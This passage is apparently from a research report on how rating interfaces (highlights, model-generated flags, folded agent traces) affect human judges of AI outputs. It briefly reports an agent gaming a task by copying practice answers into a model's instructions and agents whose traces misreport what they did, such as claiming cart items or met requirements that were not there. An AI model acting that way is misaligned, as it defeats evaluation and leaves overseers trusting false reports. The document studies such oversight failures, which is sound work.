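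Raters can also do the marking themselves. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters highlight the passages they like and dislike in two responses, give a reason for each, and then choose a response. These marks also can't save reading time, but they record which passages the rater noticed. If a rater preferred the torte and had highlighted only the timings and the serving tip, a reviewer could see that the almonds had played no part in the choice.

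## When highlights and flags are wrong

Highlights and flags can mark harmless text and miss the passage that matters. In the cooking chat, a model might flag the sponge's baking time as suspiciously short and leave the almonds in the torte unmarked. The rater would then have reason to doubt only the sponge, even though the torte is the dangerous cake.

### Highlights of known quality

In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) deliberately gave some crowd workers bad highlights. Workers read one document at a time and answered a question about it. For 135 abstracts of scientific papers, the question was whether the study involved people aged 60 or over, and for another 150, whether it involved technology for online social interaction. The other documents were 400 Amazon reviews, and workers decided whether each was about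 a book.

Most of the highlights came from other workers, who had marked the passages that supported their own answers. Two researchers graded the highlights. A good highlight contained enough information for the right decision, and a suboptimal one helped, but the document had a better passage. A neutral highlight gave no relevant information, and a bad one could lead to the wrong answer. Good and suboptimal highlights counted as useful.

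The researchers then split 1,337 workers into six groups. Four groups saw useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents and useless ones on the rest. A fifth group saw several people's highlights merged, with a stronger colour where more people had marked the same words. The last group saw no highlights.

Useful highlights did not make workers significantly more accurate. Without highlights, the median worker got 67% of the abstracts right on each question and 94% of the reviews. With useful highlights on every document, the median rose to 78% on the question about age, which could be chance, and stayed the same on the other two questions. Useless highlights did some harm. On the technology question, workers who saw only useless highlights did significantly worse than workers who saw only useful ones.

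Grouping the judgments by the kind of highlight on each document makes the damage clearer. The table gives F1 scores for the technology question. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1. The columns show the share of documents in each group that had useful highlights. Without highlights, the score was 0.717.

| Highlight on the document | 0% useful | 33% useful | 66% useful | 100% useful |
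|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | – | 0.731 | 0.725 | 0.744 |
| Suboptimal | – | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.710 |
| Neutral | 0.700 | 0.685 | 0.681 | – |
| Bad | 0.333 | 0.178 | 0.551 | – |

Highlights on irrelevant text did little harm, but misleading ones did a lot. Some of that harm may come from the documents, since abstracts that attract misleading highlights may be easy to misread anyway. Bad highlights also seem to have done more harm when a third of the highlights were useful than when none were. Perhaps people learn to ignore all highlights if they never see a useful one.

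Ramírez and colleagues found that workers answering the technology question took a median of 32.5 seconds without highlights, while the fastest group, whose highlights were all useless, took 18.5 seconds. The researchers think these workers learned to look at the rest of the text instead. But a worker who ignored the highlights should have taken about as long as one who had none. Highlights may also make people read less carefully, whatever text they mark.

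Highlights saved more time when the work was more demanding. In a second experiment, 255 workers judged only long abstracts on the technology question, and 83% of the highlights were useful. With six abstracts on a page instead of three, highlights cut the median time per decision from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. With twelve pages instead of six, they cut it from 31.5 to 20.7 seconds. Median accuracy was 67% with and without highlights.

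Many workers left after seeing the page of six abstracts. Of those assigned to it, 41% took on the task when it had highlights and 23% when it did not. The workers who stayed without highlights may therefore have been more committed, which would hide any gain in accuracy from the highlights.

Long documents took only one to five seconds more to judge than short ones, even when they were more than three times as long. With highlights, long abstracts on the technology question took less time than short ones. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people rely more on the highlighted text as documents get longer. Long transcripts are the main reason to want highlights in a rating interface, but they are also where a misleading highlight could do the most harm.

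The researchers also tried three machine-learning programs as highlighters, with 1,035 workers. Between 18% and 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the program and the question, and every program's highlights led to lower F1 scores than no highlights. One program looked for text that answered the question and always highlighted something, even when the abstract contained no relevant evidence. A current model would do much better, but a flagging tool that has to mark something in every pair would still mark text when there was nothing relevant to flag.

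Newer highlights can mislead people too. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students had up to two minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question was right. Highlights linked the answer to the supporting facts in the question. Students who saw them were nearly 25% faster and judged right answers more accurately, but the highlights tended to make them believe an answer was right.

### Flags on translation errors

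Researchers who compare translation systems have tested model-generated flags on professionals. Without flags, the usual method is *Error Span Annotation*, which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced. An annotator marks the faulty words in a translation, grades each fault as minor or major, and scores the whole translation from 0 to 100.

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), a program based on GPT-4 first marked suspected errors. Twenty-one professional translators could then delete, change or add marks before scoring the translations themselves. The study used 207 short English passages, averaging 18 words, each with 13 German translations.

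The flags cut the time per passage only from 58 to 52 seconds, or about 10%. The paper's main figure, time per marked error, fell from 71 to 31 seconds, mostly because there were more marks. Annotators working alone marked 0.45 errors per passage. With the flags they ended up with 1.63, most of which the program had marked before they began. The average score also dropped, from 81.8 to 76.7, probably because the marks drew attention to faults.

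The correlation between two annotators' scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533. For scores calculated from the marks, it rose from 0.327 to 0.671, which the researchers attributed to the pre-filled marks. When some annotators repeated the work after two months, the flags raised their agreement with their earlier scores from 0.222 to 0.486. A person who follows the same flags twice will look consistent, so this increase doesn't show better judgment either.

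Where the program had flagged exactly one error, the translators removed the flag in 28% of the passages and left the passage as it was in 62%. They edited as much at the end of the task as at the start, so they did not become steadily more reliant on the flags.

To test for missing flags, Zouhar and colleagues damaged some translations without marking the damage, then compared how annotators treated the damaged and undamaged versions.

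| Response to the damaged translation | Without flags | With flags elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked the damage | 56% | 71% |
| Annotator gave it a lower score than the undamaged version | 86% | 76% |

People who saw flags found the damage more often, but their scores reflected it less reliably. The damage was also crude. In one example, a meeting somebody had postponed "again yesterday" became a "meeting squirrels are never", which is hard to miss. The almonds in the torte would be much easier to overlook.

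Annotators trusted the program a little less after they caught it missing something. Annotators accepted 84% of the suggested marks in documents just before a damaged one and 73% in documents just after it.

Zouhar and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the passages the program left unmarked, about a quarter of the total. Annotators also marked nothing in 88% of these, which they treat as a sign that the program misses few errors. They propose skipping such passages, which would cut the budget by almost 25%. But annotators may take the absence of marks to mean there is nothing to look for, which could produce the same 88% even if the program missed many errors.

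In a study at Google, *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators review existing error marks without knowing whether a person or a program had made them. In one document for each language pair, the researchers added false marks, graded as major errors, to one or two words that no earlier annotator had faulted. The translators deleted 82.3% of these marks in Chinese-to-English translations and 70.8% in English-to-German translations. They kept 12.8% and 24.8% unchanged, respectively.

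The researchers had expected annotators to keep almost none of the planted marks. The averages don't show how much annotators differed. The median annotator kept 8.8% and 13.5%, while one English–German annotator kept 78.8%. An interface could plant a few false flags among the real ones to find annotators like this one. The planted marks were random, though, and a false flag on something plausible would probably fool more people.

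Zouhar and colleagues also warn that a model may not recognise the kinds of mistake it makes itself, a problem that matters more for comparisons. Their assisted method used GPT-4 to set the flags, and it ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. In a preference pair, the flags could favour whichever transcript came from the model that set them, so the developer should flag with a model that produced neither transcript.

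### Suggested labels and verdicts

Flags on a translation concern faults that most experts would recognise, but many preference judgments are less clear-cut. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied how people react to suggestions when a question has several defensible answers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*.

The 410 participants read quotations from community discussions, many of them about health and vaccination in New York, and picked the matching themes from a list. The New York list had 20 labels. Some participants worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the answer form. Five people labelled each quotation.

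The researchers then checked how many of GPT-4's suggested labels the annotators had also chosen. The table shows the result for the New York quotations.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the highlighted form. Suggestions also changed how common each theme appeared to be. People applied the label for basing vaccine decisions on data to 4 of 200 quotations without suggestions, making it the rarest label in its group, and to 19 with plain-text suggestions. An analyst could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two sets of labels about what mattered to that community.

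GPT-4 also appeared to be a much better labeller when it was scored against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1 score was 0.79, compared with 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone. Participants with suggestions took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quotation compared with 54 for those without, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and believed they had understood the task better, but they did no better on the questions that tested basic understanding.

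This doesn't prove the suggestions made the labels worse. Nobody knows the right answers, and a person who has to remember 20 labels may overlook some that a suggestion would bring to mind. Schroeder and colleagues say researchers need to be confident that the model's interpretation is more correct than the annotators' before they treat the higher agreement as a good sign.

Where a right answer exists, it's possible to see which bad suggestions people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a statement about the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The researchers had written the statements themselves and made some of them wrong. They counted two kinds of mistake separately:

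undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions,

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions.

Participants caught 82% of statements with mistyped numbers and about 77% of those that took a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions, although the definitions were on every screen. The almonds are closer to this last kind of error, because nothing in the recipe itself is wrong and the rater has to apply a condition from message 2.

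Participants who had to supply the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more suggestions, both wrong and right. A rating interface would have the same effect if it asked for a written reason to dismiss a flag but not to accept one. It should ask for a reason in both cases or in neither.

People who disliked AI were more accurate than people who liked it, because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Paying a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites the study, says automation bias (relying too much on automated output and discounting evidence against it) appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

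A flag's content also matters. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged the truth of claims using ChatGPT's explanations, passages retrieved by a search, or no aid.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

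If these rates applied to all claims, the explanations would beat the passages only if ChatGPT were right more than about 70% of the time. That threshold is rough because the estimates vary a lot between people. Still, the comparison favours flags that point to the evidence over flags that only give a verdict, such as "The torte is unsafe".

### Two causes of higher agreement

When flags raise agreement, they may be showing raters evidence that they would have missed, or the raters may be copying the same hint. Agreement alone is not enough to tell which is happening.

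Suppose two raters each pick the better branch 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. Now a model flags one branch in each pair as the worse one, and it is also right 70% of the time. Each rater copies the flag on a random half of the pairs and ignores it on the others. Both copy it on a quarter of the pairs and always agree there. On the rest they agree 58% of the time, as before. The total is

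0.25 + 0.75 × 0.58 = 68.5%.

Agreement has risen by about ten points, and both raters are still right 70% of the time.

If the flags instead point to evidence and raise each rater's accuracy to 80%, the raters agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, which is almost the same figure.

To test whether raters are copying the flags or finding real evidence, the developer can give them flags from different models whose errors are unrelated. Agreement would fall back to 58% if the raters were copying, because they would be copying different flags, but it would stay at 68% if they had found real evidence. In practice, different models share some errors, so the test will make copying look a little rarer than it is.

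Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, ran an experiment of this kind on grammar. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a value already seen. Five trained students at MIT annotated 360 sentences with each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and the type of link between them. For each sentence, one student wrote the labels from scratch and another corrected them. Two more corrected the output of Turbo and RBG, two parsers (programs that analyse grammar). The students making corrections did not know where the labels had come from.

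The table shows how often each parser got a word's link and its type right, measured against each set of corrected labels.

| Labels used as the right answers | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers were equally accurate when scored against human labels. Each scored six to seven points higher when the reference answers were corrected versions of its own output, but only two to three points higher when they were corrected versions of the other parser's output. Most of the gain therefore depended on which parser's output the reviewer had seen. If the parsers had been showing reviewers something true about the sentences, both should have gained about equally.

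The student who had not worked on a sentence then judged its disputed labels without knowing their source. When the dispute was over which word another depends on, judges preferred the human labels in 64% of disagreements with Turbo's set and 61% with RBG's. They preferred the human version about 78% of the time when a reviewer had approved a link that only one parser proposed, and 58% when both parsers had proposed it. Berzak and colleagues suggest that people could review only the labels that parsers agree on and do the others from scratch. An interface could likewise show only flags that two different models both set.

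The comparison of quality is a bit unfair to the parsers, because two people had worked on each human-made label and only one on each parser-made label. Whether a hint helps depends partly on how much human work it replaces. In an earlier study by Marcus and colleagues (1993), which Berzak and colleagues discuss, people labelled parts of speech either from scratch or by correcting a program's labels. Agreement was 92.8% from scratch and 96.5% with corrections, and the corrected labels were also better.

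Flags can also help. Riley and colleagues found that when translators reviewed marks that people had made, they agreed more often about which of two translations was better, with the agreement score for English to German rising from 0.57 to as much as 0.66. The study measured agreement only between annotators who had not seen each other's marks, so the increase could not have come from copying a shared hint. It came mostly from errors that the first pass had missed. Even translators who reviewed their own marks found 30% to 41% more errors.

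Riley and colleagues then used these reviewed labels as a standard. In almost every comparison, translators who started from a program's marks came closer to the standard than translators who started without marks, and they took 2% to 12% less time. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, scores given with flags also matched an earlier expert evaluation of the same translations better than scores given without them. Professionals who review marks carefully probably gain some evidence from them, but it is less clear that hurried crowd workers would.

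### A first judgment before the flag

An interface can also have raters decide before it shows them any flags, as the tool for judging privacy leaks did with its list of differences. The developer can then see from the record which verdicts the flags changed and check whether the changes were improvements.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first estimated whether tissue samples were above or below a 25% threshold and then saw a model's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the model's side of the threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The advice therefore did slightly more harm than good, which a count of how often the experts followed it would not have shown. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct answers more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

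*WhoSaidIt* (2026) used the same order when people labelled what a text revealed about its speaker. A later review found that the original labels were mostly right, but that people had missed about half of the cases in many categories. The model found some of these, including an Italian remark that something didn't look vegetarian. The aid could also help a rater who had missed the nut allergy, but as with the privacy tool, it can't save any reading time.

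All of these tests depend on knowing the right answer, and the answer key can contain the same errors as the aid. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a program trained on labels from a public database. Measured against that database's labels, the program was right 70% of the time and raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%.

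A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays again without seeing the old labels or the program's answers. They found 23 of the 50 images too unclear to judge. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without the program and 80.8% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The result isn't conclusive, because a smaller set of images makes any gain harder to detect and the panel members had often disagreed before they discussed the cases. But a student who copied the program's mistake could count as correct under the old labels, because the database contained the same mistake.

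The experts who decide the right answer for a preference pair should therefore read both transcripts without flags. If they had seen the flag on the sponge's baking time, they might have chosen the torte, and every rater misled by that flag would have counted as accurate.

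## Folding and annotating the traces of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task by taking actions such as opening web pages, running commands or placing orders. Its trace records the conversation, the actions and their results, so it can be far longer than a chat. In coding runs like those Shu and colleagues aligned, a single step can return a whole file. Agent software often folds the trace by grouping the steps, putting a short summary over each group and hiding the detail until the reader clicks.

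*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes in agent traces. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. They checked one trace at a time and never chose between two, but a rater comparing two traces has to do the same checking on each, so the mistakes participants missed are relevant here.

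### What people missed in a folded trace

The agent in all three studies was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser for its user. Its screen lists the steps of the agent's plan, with a line of text for each action. When the user collapses a step, a summary replaces its actions. A panel beside the text holds screenshots, and an icon next to each action opens the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes, the screen shows a summary with the final answer.

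In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but the final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

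Most of the mistakes were small. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants realised this. Magentic-UI had prompted one, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

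The one failed pizza order had a different cause. The log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Unfolding the log wouldn't have helped, because the full text contained the same error. The participant needed to look at the browser or a screenshot.

Nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace was verbose, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. Some also chose not to check things they doubted. One said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after noticing that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website.

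The study had no comparison group with a different display, so we don't know how many of these errors people would have caught without the folding. The tasks also had less definite answers than they seemed to. Ticket prices at the aquarium vary by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. One of the three also got only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Two raters with such different standards could read the same pair of traces carefully and still disagree.

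### A flowchart, citations or a list of requirements

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three shorter displays and tested them on finished tasks. Participants read the question and the agent's answer, looked at one of the displays, and decided whether the answer was correct. They could also say there wasn't enough information to tell. The original trace stayed available on the right of the screen.

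The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer and ticked those the agent had met. Below them, it listed assumptions the agent had made that could change the answer, for example that the buyer of a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

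| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers are consistent with 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23, so each display has only three more catches than the one above it.

The gaps may also come from differences between the questions, because each display had its own three, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. If every participant caught the error in one question and 30% caught it in the other, a display would score 65% whatever its design. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the opening study and already knew the original trace.

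The list of requirements took about a third longer to use than the other displays, and its users turned to the original trace more often (eight times, against four for the flowchart and two for the citations). Some found the list hard to connect to what the agent had done, and one reported mainly having to check the whole run. The list had the best results, perhaps partly because it confused participants enough to send them back to the evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raise a similar possibility as a question for future work.

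They think people missed errors mainly because a reasonable-looking process reassured them. Six of the 12 participants defended accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's steps made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." The flowchart, which showed the process most prominently, had the lowest catch rate. A box labelled "read the reviews" looks fine even if the agent read the wrong reviews.

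One participant saw from the sequence of steps that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required. An outline of the steps can reveal that one is missing, but not whether the agent carried out the others properly.

Four participants accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting evidence on the screen, and five did not look at every screenshot when several supported the same point. Participants ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last in overall preference, but those who ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first.

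### Linked highlights, and confidence in wrong answers

The final interface combined the original trace with the requirements and assumptions. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted the evidence in both. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the trace was inconclusive, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

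Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent that used GPT-5, a leading model at the time. They judged four with this interface and four with a copy of the original, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per question and could use the web freely. The researchers balanced the order and the questions across participants, which they had not done when comparing the three shorter displays.

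The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. For example, participants took an average of 271 seconds to catch a wrong answer with the original interface and 230 seconds with the new one, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. The difference of −41 seconds gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. The researchers call values around 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

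| Measure | Original interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when the participant caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the participant caught an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
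| Confidence when the participant missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence when the participant accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the interface may have no effect on speed.

Accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points with the new interface, or 2 judgments out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. The gain came from right answers, because participants rejected two of these with the original interface and none with the new one.

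The change in confidence is the more worrying result for anyone collecting labels. With the original interface, participants were clearly less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64 on average) than when they accepted a right one (5.05), so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new interface, the averages were 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, so confidence no longer helped to tell them apart.

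A filter like Bai and colleagues', which dropped the weakest preferences, depends on this kind of signal. If raters felt as the participants did with the original interface, the filter would remove a larger share of the mistaken acceptances than of the correct ones. With the new interface, it would remove about the same share of each.

The result on confidence is tentative. Its interval starts at 0.01, just above zero, and the paper reports about ten effect sizes, so one interval could exclude zero by chance. The calculation also treats the judgments as independent, although some participants contributed several.

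Still, the design of the interface may explain the rise. The researchers prepared the requirements, ticks and highlights by hand, following the agent's own account of what it had done. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the interface displayed a green tick. One participant complained that the interface showed only the check mark, with no degree of confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a row of highly visible ticks could have contributed to the false confidence.

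Suppose the cooking assistant were an agent that also ordered the ingredients. Its list of requirements might include "no nuts", because the user mentioned the allergy in message 2. That would be an advantage over an interface that hides the message. But if the agent had looked only at the product's name and recorded in its trace that the cake mix was nut-free, the rater would see a tick beside the most important requirement, and might be less likely to open the product page than a rater with no list.

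In an automatic version of the interface, a model would have to write the requirements, identify the assumptions and choose the highlights, and it could get any of these wrong. Accuracy with the hand-made version is therefore probably higher than it would be with an automatic one.

The free use of the web may also have hidden a benefit, because many participants did the task themselves, which would have made the two interfaces perform more alike. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life. Raters with a minute or two per pair wouldn't have time to, so they would depend more on the display, which could help or hurt their judgments.

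No version of the interface could show everything that the agent had failed to look for. Every participant thought the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough on at least one question, and some wondered whether there were better sources it had never opened. Comparing two traces could help. If one agent checked the aquarium's page for residents and the other didn't, the first trace shows the rater a question that the second leaves out. But if both agents omit the same thing, the rater gets no hint.

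### Looking up facts in a trace

Some displays make a trace easier to search without rating its contents. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program for watching and directing several agents at once, each shown at its own desk in a pixel-art office. The program puts each agent's reasoning, tool requests and results on visually distinct cards. A chart shows how long the agent spent on each activity, and other tabs list the files it wrote and the commands it ran.

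The researchers compared it with Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the Hermes agent. Both programs offered the same categories of information, but dashboard users had to compare the times on individual messages to find out, for instance, how long the agent had spent on something.

Eight participants each read two traces, one in each program. In one task, the agent had trained a small image classifier. In the other, it had repeatedly revised the instructions that a language model receives before answering medical questions. The runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes. For each trace, participants answered 14 or 15 questions about what the agent had done, how it had spent its time, which files it had produced, which commands it had run and what had gone wrong.

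Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard, a saving of 38% (p = 0.023). AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about output files (74 seconds) and about how the agent had spent its time (59 seconds). Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031). One participant scored only 50% with the dashboard, and without that score the dashboard's average would have been about 84%.

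This result is more encouraging than Magentic-UI's because speed and accuracy both improved, but the tasks were very different. The quiz told participants where to find the relevant information, so it measured how quickly people can look something up once they know what to look for. Participants checking Magentic-UI's answers had to work out which details mattered. Zhao and colleagues' study was also small, and they describe their participants as rather homogeneous.

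Two of their own traces show what a rater would still have to judge. In one run of the medical task, the agent broke the task's rules by copying the answers to the practice questions into the instructions. The language model then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the test. In the other run, the agent began to do the same but stopped and rewrote the instructions, and the model scored 40% on the practice questions and 45% on the test. A folded trace that displayed only the practice scores would make the run that broke the rules look much better. AgentGUI could bring a rater to the file with the copied answers sooner, but the rater would have to open it and realise what the copying meant.

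AgentGUI can also produce something like the list of requirements automatically. A language model called the manager divides the task into verifiable criteria, looks for evidence in the trace and the agent's files, and judges each criterion. In a separate experiment, agents had to create 15 files, and the manager sent a report back to any agent that did not finish. After one report, the completion rate of an agent running on a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 44% to 78%.

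That experiment tested whether the report helped the agent, not whether it helped a person. Its scoring program checked only that the files existed. A checklist for a task like this is easy to generate and verify, but a criterion like "the recipe respects everything the user said" is much harder to verify.

### Two ways to show raters a pair of traces

Two studies from September 2026 had people compare pairs of agent traces directly, but took nearly opposite approaches to what to show on screen.

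Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, built pairs of customer-service traces with known winners to test language models that score agents. They instructed an agent to behave well, adequately or badly on one criterion, generated two traces of the same task at different levels, and used other models to filter out unconvincing pairs. Six people then judged 150 unfiltered pairs to check the labels.

Raters compared each pair on one criterion, either friendliness, clarity of communication, or how much the agent did to settle the customer's problem. The two conversations appeared together, but the agent's list of tools, the company policy it had to follow, any knowledge base, and the results of its tool calls and searches stayed collapsed until the rater clicked on them. The instructions said, "You do not need any of it for most pairs." They also suggested spending about a minute on each pair and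 warned that thinking too much might hurt.

A minute is very little time for some of this material. A typical telecom conversation in the study had 48 messages, so a pair had 96. The telecom policy is 3,715 words long, which would take more than 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Even if the policies had been on screen, raters couldn't have read them in the suggested time.

Closing the tool results carries more risk. Tool errors occurred in 48% of the simulated telecom sessions and 34% of the retail sessions. An agent might tell a customer that it has changed a booking when the tool returned an error. If that result is closed, a rater judging how well the agent resolved the problem sees only the agent's claim. A rater judging friendliness would usually not need the result.

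The language models that filtered the pairs received the tool descriptions and the policy as part of their instructions. Human raters had the same information available, as Chang and colleagues say, but had to choose to open it. The interface recorded each rater's choice and confidence, which don't show whether the rater consulted the policy.

Agreement was modest. Two raters on the same three-person panel made the same choice on 67.6% of pairs on average, and all three agreed on 51%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like Cohen's kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.35. It was 0.45 on one panel and 0.24 on the other.

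The closed documents don't explain the results by criterion well. The majority vote matched the intended winner on 90% of the unfiltered friendliness pairs, 68% of those about resolving the problem and 62% of those about clarity. Clarity had the lowest match, even though a rater can judge it almost entirely from the visible conversation. Some of the instructed agents may not have behaved differently enough for anyone to notice.

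Raters agreed more on the 41 pairs where all three said they were certain (alpha 0.55) than on the rest (alpha 0.27). This doesn't show that the certain raters were right, since all three could leave the same error folded and still be certain.

*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language test for agents that book rides, kept much more on the screen. To find out which of two successful runs was more efficient, it showed raters both full transcripts, the background to the user's request and the rubric for judging success. It hid the models' names, the number of tool calls and messages, the scores and other raters' decisions.

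Raters judged the runs on whether they avoided unnecessary detours, such as repeated tool calls or needless questions to the user. The instructions told them to ignore tone, politeness and style, and encouraged them to declare a tie when the runs were comparably efficient. Raters needed the background because an extra tool call can be useful. For example, if the user changes an order, the agent may have to apply the user's preferred driver again, which is different from repeating a badly formed request.

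The researchers were fitting an efficiency score that falls by about 12% for each tool call and about 22% for each message to the user beyond a human reference level. If raters had seen the counts of tool calls and messages, they might have used them as a shortcut, and the score would then have appeared to predict human judgments that the counts had partly shaped.

The table sets the two designs side by side.

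| | Chang and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Friendliness, clarity or resolving the problem | Efficiency |
| Closed until clicked | Tool results, tool list, policy, knowledge base | None reported |
| Withheld completely | The instructions that steered the agents | Model names, step counts, scores, other raters' decisions |
| Possible answers | One side or the other | One side, the other or a tie |
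| Pairs | 150 | 400 |
| Labels per pair | Three, from two panels of three raters | Usually one, with a second rater on 40 pairs |
| Agreement between two raters | 67.6% | 78.3% on 23 pairs, 100% on 17 pairs |

Second opinions agreed with the primary rater's on 78.3% of the pairs that differed only in the number of tool calls (Cohen's kappa 0.66), and on 100% of the pairs in which the number of messages to the user also differed. Only 40 pairs got a second opinion, which is little evidence about the other 360, and Han and colleagues list their reliance on one primary rater as a limitation.

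These figures don't show that full transcripts work better than closed documents. The ride-booking raters answered a narrower question about runs that had all succeeded, and the customer-service raters couldn't declare a tie. Neither study tried a second display, so neither can show how its choice of display affected the ratings.

The ride-booking results suggest that raters would lose useful detail if an interface folded a trace into a few totals. In 22 held-out pairs where only the tool calls differed, raters preferred the run with fewer calls 11 times and the run with more calls 11 times. The fitted score always favours the run with fewer calls in such pairs, so it did no better than chance. In one run, the agent guessed five wrong locations before it used the destination the user had given it, which was plainly wasteful. A label reading "18 extra tool calls" would not have shown raters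 whether the calls were wasteful like these or careful checks.

Both research groups could test their displays with material they already have. Chang and colleagues automatically checked whether each agent had completed its task, and in 58 of the 329 final pairs about resolving the problem, one agent scored higher than the other, so those pairs have an answer that doesn't depend on raters. One group of raters could judge them with the tool results open and another with the results closed. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 75% would take about 330 choices per group, or six raters each judging all 58 pairs, and somewhat more because choices about the same pair aren't independent. The ride-booking researchers could show the step counts to half of their raters and see whether the even split on tool calls moved towards the run with fewer.

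## Judging consistency when the earlier turns are out of sight

The argument for showing only the branches is that the shared prefix can't count in favour of either transcript, so a rater who only has to pick the better one can skip it.

The conclusion doesn't follow. An exam question is the same for every candidate, but nobody marks the answers without it.

A little algebra shows which part of the argument is right. Suppose a careful judge's score for a transcript is the sum of three numbers: v(z) for the prefix z, v(a) for the branch a on its own, and f(z, a) for how well the branch fits the prefix. Transcript A's lead over transcript B is then

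[v(a) − v(b)] + [f(z, a) − f(z, b)].

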